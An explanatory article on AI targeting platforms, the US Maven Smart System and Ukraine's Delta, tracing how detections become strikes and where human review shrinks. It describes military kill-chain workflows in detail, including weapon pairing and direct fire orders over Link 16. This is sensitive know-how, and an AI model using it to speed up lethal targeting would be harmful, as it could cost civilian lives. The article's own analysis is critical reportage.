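# AI targeting platforms and the time from sensor to shooter: how Maven and Delta work, and where human judgment is lost

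## What does it mean to shorten the time from sensor to shooter?

Sensor-to-shooter time is the time from a sensor's first observation of a target to the moment someone fires a weapon at it. The sensor may be a drone's camera, a satellite or a radar, and the shooter may be an artillery battery, a bomber or the pilot of another drone. In between, people have to notice the target, establish what and where it is, check that they may lawfully attack it, choose a weapon, get permission and pass on the order. Over the past decade the United States and Ukraine, among others, have built software that does parts of this work and sends the results from one person to the next, and a process that often took hours or days can now take minutes. The main American platform is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a product of the data company Palantir. Ukraine's counterpart is Delta, a shared live map that connects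 sensors, analysts, commanders and strike crews.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose neither Maven nor Delta exists yet, and a surveillance drone films a truck, possibly carrying rockets, parked beside a wood.

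An analyst had to watch the drone's video, notice the truck and report it as a possible target, but often nobody was watching. Cameras outnumbered trained analysts throughout the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone ever reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Commanders also waited hours for new satellite pictures.

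To fix the truck, staff at the air operations center (the headquarters that runs an air campaign) turned more sensors on it to confirm its identity and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. That could require taking a second drone off another job, which someone had to authorize. Staff also gathered whatever else the military knew about the place, such as radar tracks and intercepted signals, sometimes as paper printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated from memory in a March 2026 interview that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

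Tracking meant keeping a sensor on the truck without a break. If the truck drove into a tunnel and the operators lost it, they had to fix its position again and possibly find it again.

Most of the legal checks and calculations happen in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff checked the truck against the commander's priorities, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimated the harm to nearby civilians. They worked out which munition would be effective, which aircraft carried it and whether that aircraft had enough fuel to get there. Military lawyers advised, and a commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approved the strike. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

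Then, in the engagement step, a crew had to receive and understand the order, and someone confirmed once more that the target was hostile. Afterwards a sensor observed the spot again, and analysts assessed whether the strike had worked and whether to repeat it.

So the waiting arose in different places, for different reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for all the US services, describes finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as heavy on sensors, and targeting and engaging as heavy on labor and decisions. There was also the plain business of moving information about. Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to work across eight or nine separate systems and carried detections between them by hand. (A detection is the mark that a computer-vision model puts on an image where an object of some class probably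 is.)

The chain could still run quickly when it had to. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood at about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater, so most of the hour passed before the aircraft turned. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. A quicker strike might have hit him if he had been there and left before the bombing, but if the report was wrong, it would only have hit the wrong people sooner.

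### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

An air campaign runs on a daily document, the air tasking order, which sets out what crews will do over a given 24 hours. Staff usually take 72 to 96 hours to prepare one, so about five orders are in progress at any time, at stages from early planning to assessment of the last day's strikes. Deliberate targeting adds targets to this plan. If the truck belongs to a depot that analysts have watched for weeks, targeteers, the trained specialists of a targeting cell, can build a file on the depot, choose aim points, estimate the damage around it and schedule the strike for Thursday. Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late for the plan, such as the same truck seen for the first time at noon on a road. The steps are essentially the same, but the staff may have only minutes to complete them.

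The Air Force warns against treating this as a distinction between buildings and vehicles. A building can become an urgent target within an afternoon, while planners can prepare an attack on a mobile launcher days ahead and hold it until the launcher appears. The Joint Chiefs call such a launcher an on-call target.

In dynamic targeting, speed is measured by how long the truck stays in view before someone fires. In deliberate targeting, it is mostly measured by how many targets a staff can prepare in a day, since the commander chooses when to strike and a target may stay on a list for weeks without causing a problem. Public statements tend to conflate delay with output. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That is an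 output of about 340 targets a day, and it doesn't show how long any single target was in view before it was struck.

The distinction also affects when people make their judgments. For a planned target, the Joint Chiefs write, the last steps before the strike simply confirm, verify and validate earlier decisions. The officer who approves the strike on Thursday may do little more than that, which can be reasonable if others studied the target properly on Monday and nothing has changed since. When a truck is first seen at noon, nobody has studied it in advance. Staff have the commander's general guidance and priorities, but they must judge this particular truck in the minutes available. Doctrine asks for the same rigor in both cases but accepts less detail in the dynamic one, where a target is ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. People must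 also judge how much intelligence is enough, and they have little time to do it.

### Why armies want speed, and what the time was for

The simplest reason to shorten the time from sensor to shooter is that targets such as trucks can drive away. Military planners call the period in which an attack on a target can succeed its window of vulnerability. If the target can move quickly, information about its position is soon out of date. A launcher may fire and leave, or it may fire at the people deciding what to do about it, so waiting can lead to friendly deaths as well as missed chances.

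The Air Force itself warns that compressing the decision carries risks. Staff have less time to coordinate, which raises the risk to friendly troops and civilians. They may send a poorly suited munition because it is already in the air. They give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, and the aircrew may fly without the jamming support that a planned mission would have had. The Air Force tells commanders to weigh these risks against the risk of losing the target, and says they may accept more risk when the threat is grave.

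Whether a faster chain is better therefore depends on where the time was saved. Nothing is lost when a sergeant no longer has to retype coordinates from one screen into another, but something may be lost when people have less time to estimate civilian harm or take a second look at the truck. A single figure for the whole chain does not show which of these steps was shortened.

Changes other than AI also save time. The Air Force expects large gains from setting priorities before any target appears, rehearsing, and working on several steps at once. An aircraft that carries both a camera and a missile can find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and may then strike it without a lengthy approval process. When commanders credit software with a faster chain, some of the gain may come from changes like these made at the same time.

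### Maven and Delta

Maven began because there were too few people to watch drone video. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said in a speech that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). On April 26, 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that founded the project, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to supply the campaign against the Islamic State with computer vision that would detect and classify objects in drone footage and raise alerts. Cukor's aims that summer were limited, according to the department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The models would recognize 38 classes of object, and one analyst would eventually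 do the work of two or perhaps three. He said that "AI will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

Google was an early partner, but within a year its employees and then the public had learned about its role, and it withdrew in 2018 after staff protests. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards. The project also changed from a tool for watching video into one for directing fire. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Pentagon leaders had started with intelligence needs but saw a use for the software in artillery, and developed it with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. There is little evidence about how the early versions affected civilians, and it is not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early use in Somalia and reported that civilian harm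 rose when AI entered US targeting there. A rise over the same period does not show that the software caused it, but Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm either.

This effort produced the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir builds for the Department of Defense. Project Maven remains the name of the wider programme, which also produces the detection models. A five-year contract in May 2024 opened the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. By September 2026 all of the commands used it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Allies are buying the platform too, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026.

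Delta began as a map to show troops in the Donbas where the enemy was. Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group, started work on it in 2015 and had a prototype in 2016, as Militarnyi's *Delta system has proven its compatibility with Link 16* (2023) reports. After the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, the developers moved it to the cloud, and Ukrainian forces used it in the defense of Kyiv. The Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, and the whole defense sector had adopted it by August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Infantry use it on phones and tablets, and generals use the same system with wider permissions. Video analysis and AI detection came later. In November 2026, Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country with access to Delta, though not to Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence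 of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026).

### Narrow components and decision support

Each platform is a collection of programs, not a single AI that looks at a battlefield and decides what to hit. Most of the programs are narrow components, meaning that each does only one task. In the truck example, a detector draws a box on the video where there is probably a vehicle. A classifier assigns what is in the box to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "civilian truck" or "rocket launcher", usually with a score for how well it fits. If the list has 38 classes, anything that belongs to none of them either goes unmarked or gets the wrong label. A ranking rule places the possible launcher on a list according to priorities that somebody has set. An optimizer compares the available weapons by distance, fuel or time to strike and proposes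 a match.

Each component in that series, like each person, works on what the previous one passed along, though no component decides to attack the truck. If the detector misses the truck, no ranking rule will place it on a list. If the classifier labels a farm vehicle a launcher, everyone later in the series starts with that label.

Software of this sort is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand; today's versions learn from data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages a target without human input at the time. Such weapons have also existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, for instance, homes in on enemy radars by itself once launched. US policy on autonomy in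 weapons, Directive 3000.09, is based on a similar distinction.

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating "AI" in general, because the risks differ from system to system. With an autonomous weapon, they worry mainly about reliability, meaning whether it will hit what its makers and operators intended. With a system that recommends targets, they also worry that people will hand over the weighty part of the decision while still formally making it. The way a screen presents a recommendation can predispose the user to agree. On this view, a human signature at the end of the chain is weak evidence that a person weighed the decision. The officer may have examined the video, doubted the label and considered leaving the truck alone, or may have seen a ranked entry with a weapon already attached and pressed a button. Both strikes would be recorded as human decisions. It therefore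 matters at which steps a person still judges and at which a person only approves.

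## How does Maven get from a detection to a strike?

On March 12, 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Cameron Stanley demonstrated Maven at AIPCon, a Palantir conference. Business Insider's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026) describes how he narrowed a list of possible targets to one car in a parking lot, had the software recommend a weapon, and then pointed to combat footage of a strike. The car is a useful example because few public sources show the software in this much detail.

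### From sensor feeds to a target entry

Maven first needs data about the car. In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, ran the platform on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the sources. Many of these sensors had their own data formats, so the developers needed an ontology, a common set of definitions under which a vehicle on a radar track and a vehicle in a photograph become the same kind of record. Stanley said it took seven years to connect everything.

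Maven shows the records as layers on a map, and the user chooses which layers to view. This choice is already a judgment, because a user who switches off a layer won't see evidence that appears only there. A common format can also hide differences between sources. A building from an old database and a vehicle filmed a minute ago may both appear as symbols on the same map, and the user has to open each record to find out how old or reliable it is, if the record includes that information.

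Computer-vision models then draw a box around each object they recognize in the images, including the car, without human input. Stanley said the original aim was to spare people from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, because they get tired and miss things. But each box holds only a position, a class and perhaps a score. Someone watching the video might have noticed a family loading shopping into the car, but a vehicle detector has no class for that. An analyst who goes from box to box may also overlook anything the models failed to mark.

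Experienced users can sometimes tell when a model is doing badly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers told Probasco they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. They had regular contact with those developers, on a 90-day cycle of building and testing. A new user at a distant headquarters may not have the experience to notice such a decline, or anyone to report it to.

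The next step is validation, in which a person checks that the box is right. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for this, that Maven makes it quick, and that the platform can therefore speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its evidence covers speed and staff numbers, and includes no figures on how often analysts catch a wrong label.

In Stanley's demonstration, the check took no visible time. He described the process as "left click, right click, left click". The right click opens a menu beside the car, and choosing "Nominate to board" adds the detection to a target list. An analyst can therefore validate and nominate a target with the same clicks. The entry presumably doesn't record how long the analyst looked at the video.

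### The target board

The list looks like the boards that office teams use to manage projects. Each target is a card that moves from left to right through columns. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript of the talk with stills, gives the column headings as deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA (battle damage assessment) and complete. The software tracks each card's position and shows the same board to everyone with access. People make the decisions that move a card along, and Stanley said that each column involves a different kind of decision.

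These headings don't include legal review, an estimate of civilian harm, or approval. US doctrine requires all three, and staff may do that work within one of the columns or in another program. But a later user can't tell from the headings alone whether anyone has done it for this car.

According to Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026), once an officer has selected a weapon, Maven either sends the target to another officer for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on which user is logged in. Baker worked from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, so the rules at a particular headquarters may be stricter. Probasco, who interviewed people involved in building Maven and watched an exercise, also describes software that sends a strike request to the chain of command for approval.

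The approving officer starts from the card, which contains less information than the video. The officer can probably open the imagery, but a tidy card gives no reason to do so. This problem is older than Maven. According to Baker, Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studied targeting in the PowerPoint era, found that once staff had put a target on a slide, the assumptions behind it became harder to question, and more so as the folder grew thicker. Maven may make this worse because a card takes only three clicks to create.

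### Choosing a weapon and giving the order

When the card reaches the pairing stage, Maven compares the forces available nearby and recommends one. The demonstration included a window in which the user sets how much each criterion counts: time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and something labelled "AGM Match". The abbreviation probably stands for attack guidance matrix, a table in which a commander lays down in advance which kinds of target to attack, when and with what. With an option called continuous optimization switched on, the software keeps revising its recommendation as the situation changes. (The mathematics of such rankings belongs to a family of problems known as weapon-target assignment.)

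For the demonstration target, the top match was a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, with a .50-caliber machine gun. The software estimated a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds for this pairing. That estimate excludes any time people had already spent deciding that the target was worth attacking.

People make two judgments at different times. First, someone sets the weights, which means deciding, for example, how much fuel is worth burning to save a minute. Later, someone accepts the top match or picks another. The second person sees the ranking but may not see the reasoning behind the weights, which a colleague may have chosen that morning for a different sort of target. The criteria in the window don't include civilian harm. It may be considered elsewhere, for instance through limits on which munitions staff may use near houses, but in the demonstration the ranking only compares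 ways of striking the car. The list doesn't include leaving the car alone, so the officer has to think of that option unprompted.

After choosing an asset, the user can order the strike from the same screen. Klare reports that Maven also generates a course of action for the unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions. How the order reaches the weapon varies. In *Special Report*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, Rozouvan describes an example that a Palantir representative gave in May 2026. Palantir's software sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a radio data link that US and allied forces share. The pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, said that a human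 remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law.

This is a company's account of what its software can do, and it doesn't establish that American crews in Iran worked this way. But it indicates how little information might reach the last person in the chain. A Link 16 message has fixed fields for details such as position and identification, with little room for an analyst's remark that the car looked a bit small for the label. A pilot close enough to use a camera can take another look, but one who releases a missile from far away has to trust the message, and so confirms a decision that other people made with better evidence.

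### Checking the damage

After the strike, a sensor observes the spot again and someone records the result. The demonstration's damage panel listed the target as destroyed, functionally destroyed and without collateral damage, each at more than 95 percent. The stills don't show whether a model or an analyst produced these figures, or what the percentages measure. Images from above are good evidence that a car has burned out, but much weaker evidence about who was inside it or about people in the building next door.

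The check also comes too late to correct the label, and it usually isn't designed to. Suppose the car belonged to a shopkeeper and the classifier had mislabeled it as a military vehicle. The physical assessment would still read "destroyed", and the card would move to "complete". Unless someone goes back to find out what the car was, the board will show the strike as a success.

### The limits of a demonstration

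The presenter had chosen Stanley's car as the target from the start. The audience saw no false detection, no analyst who disagreed, no lawyer who asked for more time, and no queue of two hundred other cards. The scenes may not belong to one mission. Judging by Flecto's captions, the map shows Woody Island, which China holds in the South China Sea, while the recommended weapon is a machine gun on an American army vehicle. None of this is dishonest in a product demonstration, but it makes the talk better evidence of what the software can do than of how carefully people use it. Assessing their care would require figures on how often users reject a detection or a recommended weapon, how long they take to decide, and how often they are wrong. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Defense has given such figures alongside its demonstrations.

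The talk may also have made the software look more powerful than it is. A former senior defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* called it an "extended Palantir commercial". The official said viewers had concluded that AI was running the war, and that it wasn't. That is plausible, since people evidently do click at every stage, but the clicks show only that people take part. The Army's guide to data literacy, quoted by Business Insider, says staff need a "cursory understanding" of how systems like Maven function to appreciate their capabilities and limitations. That seems a low standard for someone who has to decide when a detection is wrong.

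### What Maven replaced

Maven replaced roughly eight or nine systems that staff had moved detections between by hand. (Stanley later put the number at "six, eight, ten", Defense One reported.) The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this manual work "swivel chair" analysis in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Army fire-support staff, who coordinate artillery and air strikes, often had no easy access to satellite images.

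Stanley told the conference that Project Maven began with the hypothesis that AI would work if soldiers simply had it, and that the team later rejected that hypothesis. He showed a photograph from a Scarlet Dragon exercise of an operations center full of whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides. The models produced detections quickly, which helped one person in the chain, but people still carried those detections through the rest of the process at the old pace. By his account, much of the later gain came from connecting the systems and changing the staff's procedures.

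Saving hours on retyping doesn't reduce the time people have to think, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone worried about judgment. Manual copying also produces errors, and a mistyped digit in a coordinate can kill people. But everyone who copied an entry also had to look at it, and some of them may have noticed that something was wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened. Stanley's nine-question checklist for new AI projects includes a question about how much the project reduces human input. Reducing human input is a sensible goal for retyping, but his wording doesn't distinguish retyping from review.

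### Ownership, budget and spread

Responsibility for Maven has moved within the Department of Defense. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military and the intelligence services, produced the computer-vision models that made the detections, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licenses to the platform where people judged them and managed its text functions.

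On March 9, 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo to bring Maven under the AI office and make it a program of record, meaning a formally approved acquisition program in the department's budget. The memo gave officials until the end of September to complete the change. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous standards for testing and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop. US forces were by then nine days into a war in which they used Maven to help choose targets. They had tested it earlier in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, but the platform had spread widely before it received formal status.

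Maven's funding has also grown. Palantir's five-year contract from May 2024 had a ceiling of $480 million, which the department raised a year later to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on November 13 the department announced that its AI office would become the Super Intelligence Office. The technology did not change, and *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that existing programs would continue without interruption. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office removed all but its two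 top officials from its public leadership page, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program. An anonymous source said that the previous director, an Army colonel, had left the post. A memo had promised clear lines of accountability eight months earlier, but outsiders could not find out who was in charge of Maven.

Access to Maven has kept widening since September, when it had 100,000 users. On October 1 the Marine Corps began letting authorized personnel at every level of its covered commands have their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Most of these people will never nominate a target. Maven now also holds data on logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and Stanley said the war had exposed the need for a better view of munitions stocks. Since late 2024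 Maven has also included language models that answer questions and summarize documents. The user count is therefore a poor guide to how many people take part in targeting, and a worse one to how many have the training to check a detection.

NATO has its own version, MSS NATO. In March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, the alliance's communications agency bought it for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. Allies had already tried the American system during a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Probasco explains that this was possible partly because Maven can restrict what each user sees according to role and clearance. The same feature lets the United States share a target without sharing the intelligence behind it. An allied officer may then have to approve a strike based on an entry whose sources the officer can't open, relying mainly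 on trust in the American analyst. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that one NATO official nevertheless called Maven "the Microsoft Windows of warfighting".

The comparison with an operating system fits the department's plans, because Feinberg's memo places Maven at the center of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort since 2019 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. In April 2025, GAO found that the services were pursuing projects for that wider effort largely in isolation and without clear goals, which would probably deliver the capability much more slowly, "if at all". One of GAO's three recommendations was that the department develop a framework to guide the work. CSIS's summary of the report adds that the services duplicated one another's efforts, that restrictive rules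 hindered data sharing, and that people knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments.

Maven addresses part of this criticism by giving the services one platform in place of many. But GAO also wanted the department to specify what the connected system should achieve and to track progress towards it, and adding accounts does neither. In the example of the car in the parking lot, if the best-placed unit belongs to a service whose system doesn't connect to Maven, the software may leave that unit out of the ranking. The officer who accepts the top match then won't know that a better option existed.

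## How does Delta connect drone crews to weapons?

In Ukraine's Delta, crews near the front who have a drone in the air or a weapon in range work on the same live map as their commanders. A headquarters system can easily leave these crews out. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with an American command that assists Ukraine's forces, followed one vehicle through Delta in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He wants the US Army to license Delta, so his praise needs some caution, but he is specific about who does what.

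### From a drone video to a strike

The operator in Andreasen's example watches thirty live video feeds in a program called Vezha. A battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces built Vezha for its own needs, and the defense ministry added it to Delta in 2024. Troops were then using it to review video from hundreds of drones and identify more than 4,000 objects a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*. Far more than thirty feeds are available, so the operator filters them by unit and location, which is already a judgment about where to look, as choosing map layers is in Maven.

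An alert appears beside a feed from another unit's drone. Avengers, the ministry's computer-vision platform, has marked a probable vehicle. The platform analyzes connected video in the background, including feeds the operator hasn't put on the screen, and searches mainly for vehicles and military equipment.

A person then reviews the video and decides what to call the object. Andreasen writes that reviewers classify it only as far as the evidence allows. They might enter "howitzer" or just "car", and mark it as enemy, friendly or unknown. This validation is the clearest act of judgment in the process. The "unknown" option is valuable because it lets a reviewer leave a blurred shape under a tree unclassified. Andreasen gives no figure for how often reviewers reject a detection or how long they look at one.

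The reviewer publishes the object to a layer of the Delta map, where every user with permission for that layer sees it immediately. In the example, the vehicle is inside the unit's area, a crew with a suitable weapon is close enough, and the local commander has already delegated the authority to engage, so nobody has to ask a higher headquarters. The strike crew checks whether it has the range, payload and time, and can message the crew that reported the vehicle if something is unclear.

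A module called Target Hub lets units assign, share and prioritize targets and see which ones somebody is already dealing with, so that two crews don't send drones after the same truck, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. The version that Ukraine's 8th Corps announced in March 2026 also lists the friendly units available to hit a given target.

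The route is similar when the target is a person on foot. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes a red frame appearing on a video around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered his coordinates, which placed a diamond on the map for all nearby units. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and the video of the attack to drone teams from two other units so that they could try. The frame identified the man as a Russian soldier, but only the people watching the video could notice whether he was wounded or trying to surrender, and the law of war protects soldiers in both situations.

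The last person in the chain is usually the pilot who steers the drone into the target. Some drones have a function, often called pixel lock, that tracks a target the pilot has selected and can finish the attack if jamming breaks the link. Andreasen reports that experienced pilots still often prefer to fly the last seconds by hand because they hit more reliably that way. They can adjust the aim point, follow a vehicle that moves or is partly hidden, and notice when the tracker has locked onto the wrong thing.

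Their reasons concern accuracy rather than ethics, but manual control also gives the pilot a chance to judge the target. The pilot may see the vehicle more closely than anyone has before, and can still turn away if the supposed howitzer is a tractor. Andreasen expects automatic tracking to improve and pilots to use it more. They may then pay less attention during those seconds, although they would still have video while the link held.

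### What a Delta record keeps

Each symbol on the map has a record, which can hold an image or video, the object's classification, side, location and current status, the time and source of the sighting, earlier observations, and the name or handle of the person or crew that reported it. Delta never deletes data, according to CSIS, so the record of an object grows with each new sighting. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which included when it was first seen, how many times Ukrainian units had attacked it and which units had done so. The next crew can therefore avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating an approach that has already failed.

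The same details allow a later user to question the entry. Suppose a reviewer has published the truck beside the wood as a rocket launcher. A strike crew that receives just a label and coordinates over the radio can only accept them or ask for them again. A crew that opens the Delta record may see that the supposed launch tubes look like pipes, or that the picture is forty minutes old. It can then write to the person who took the picture, who may remember that the truck drove off, rather than to a headquarters that summarized the sighting.

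No one has to open the record, though. When CSIS described the system almost three years into the full-scale war, troops were adding information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. A crew with three drones ready and a moving target has little reason to dispute a label. A long history can also look like stronger evidence than it is. If three people have confirmed a launcher, the second and third may have read the first person's label before they looked at the picture.

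### Why a shared record is faster

In a traditional hierarchy, a drone crew reports upward, an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters sets its priority, another cell assigns a weapon, and the order travels back down. If five offices each take four minutes, the target has twenty minutes to drive away. With a shared record, several of these tasks can start as soon as someone publishes the target. The first crew keeps watching the vehicle while an analyst refines the identification, a strike crew checks its range, and a commander changes the priority. The total time is then closer to the length of the slowest task than to the sum of all the tasks.

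Working in parallel carries a risk that Andreasen doesn't discuss. The analyst used to finish before anyone assigned a weapon, but now a drone may already be on its way while the analyst is still working out what the vehicle is. A correction appears on the same record that the strike crew is using, but it arrives in time only if the analyst notices the problem before the drone reaches the vehicle and someone in the crew is still reading the record.

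Delegated authority probably saves more time than the software does, at least where approval was the bottleneck. Before Target Hub, units of the 8th Corps had to write a target report, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, which sometimes took three days, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*. The outlet links the wait to a Soviet habit of deciding everything at the top and to officers' fear of punishment if they go against a superior. Software can remove the need to write and forward reports, but the wait for permission ends only when a senior commander lets a junior one decide. That change doesn't require Delta, and an army using radios and paper maps could make it too.

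AI plays a smaller part in this. Avengers can find a vehicle in video that nobody was watching, but once a person has seen the vehicle, the time until a strike depends mostly on who is allowed to decide and how the information reaches them.

Senior commanders in this system do much of their judging in advance, by setting priorities, boundaries and restrictions and deciding who may engage what. They can also watch the map and intervene. People close to the evidence make the judgment about a particular vehicle, which is good for accuracy, but fewer people are involved because nobody outside the unit has to agree. Andreasen's account includes no lawyer and no separate estimate of civilian harm between publication and strike. The lack of these checks may be tolerable on a stretch of front where nearly every vehicle is military, but it would matter much more in a town where most of them aren't.

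### Delta and Maven

Maven's target board suits a headquarters, and most American drone crews work outside it. They may report a target by voice, chat or screenshot, and staff then retype it from one program into the next. Andreasen calls Maven the closest American equivalent to Delta, but says in his experience it hasn't given local crews the same shared, intuitive picture. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joins every drone, sensor and shooting platform in a single network, and added, "Ours does not."

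In the Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision*, Gurrola and Van de Wall, two US Army officers who served with the command that assists Ukraine, blame the difference on uneven adoption, drone video that stays on local devices, and secrecy more than on technical quality. They write that Maven and related American systems are often more sophisticated than Delta. But American staff often put information on classified networks, where the drone crew or allied officer who needs it may have no account. Ukraine relies more on permissions based on a person's role and mission, so a crew can see the targets in its area without seeing everything.

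Many artillery units use another Ukrainian program, Kropyva, alongside Delta. In August 2025 the defense minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed an order to put Delta into use at all levels and said it would become the only source for data exchange in the armed forces, but Rozouvan noted in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that the date of full integration was unclear. Delta stores its data on servers abroad, which many frontline users reach through the satellite internet service Starlink. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Delta can work offline, while soldiers mostly use Palantir's software at command centers with strong internet. An offline phone may still show a map, but its user won't see later corrections, such as an analyst relabeling a launcher as a farm truck.

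The two platforms also serve different kinds of strike. Delta's crews typically use small drones to look for single vehicles and soldiers a few miles away. Staff in an air campaign may send a heavy bomb to a building that nobody on their side can see from the ground. They need munitions experts and an estimate of who is inside, so some of the offices that slow a headquarters down are necessary. Delta's design would help these offices exchange evidence, but the local commander's authority to fire couldn't replace their work.

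### The ministry's figures

On October 8, 2025, Shmyhal announced figures for the two months since his order. Avengers identified unique pieces of enemy equipment with about 70 percent accuracy and took 2.2 seconds on average to detect one, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. Another ministry text, Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, says instead that Avengers recognizes 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment in the video, "in as little as 2.2 seconds".

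These are different claims. If Avengers finds 70 percent of the visible equipment, it misses 30 of every 100 enemy vehicles in view. If 70 percent of its identifications are correct, then 30 of every 100 vehicles it identifies are something else. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Likewise, 2.2 seconds can't easily be both the average and the best case. The ministry said that updates had significantly reduced false detections, but gave no rate for them, so nobody outside can work out how many of a reviewer's alerts are wrong. (A later section takes up what follows from that.)

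Night detection was still in development at the time of the announcement, and the 70 percent figure refers to equipment, although a quarter of the hits in the same announcement were people. The figure may also not hold elsewhere. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 for access to the Avengers Labs database to train its own models. Models trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields will need fresh testing before anyone relies on them in a different country against different equipment.

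According to the announcement, Ukraine had used Delta to verify that more than 130,000 targets were destroyed or damaged in two months, or roughly 2,100 a day. The total doesn't include missed attacks or separate targets that Avengers found from those that soldiers noticed unaided. It also doesn't show how many of these targets Ukrainian crews would have hit with their older methods.

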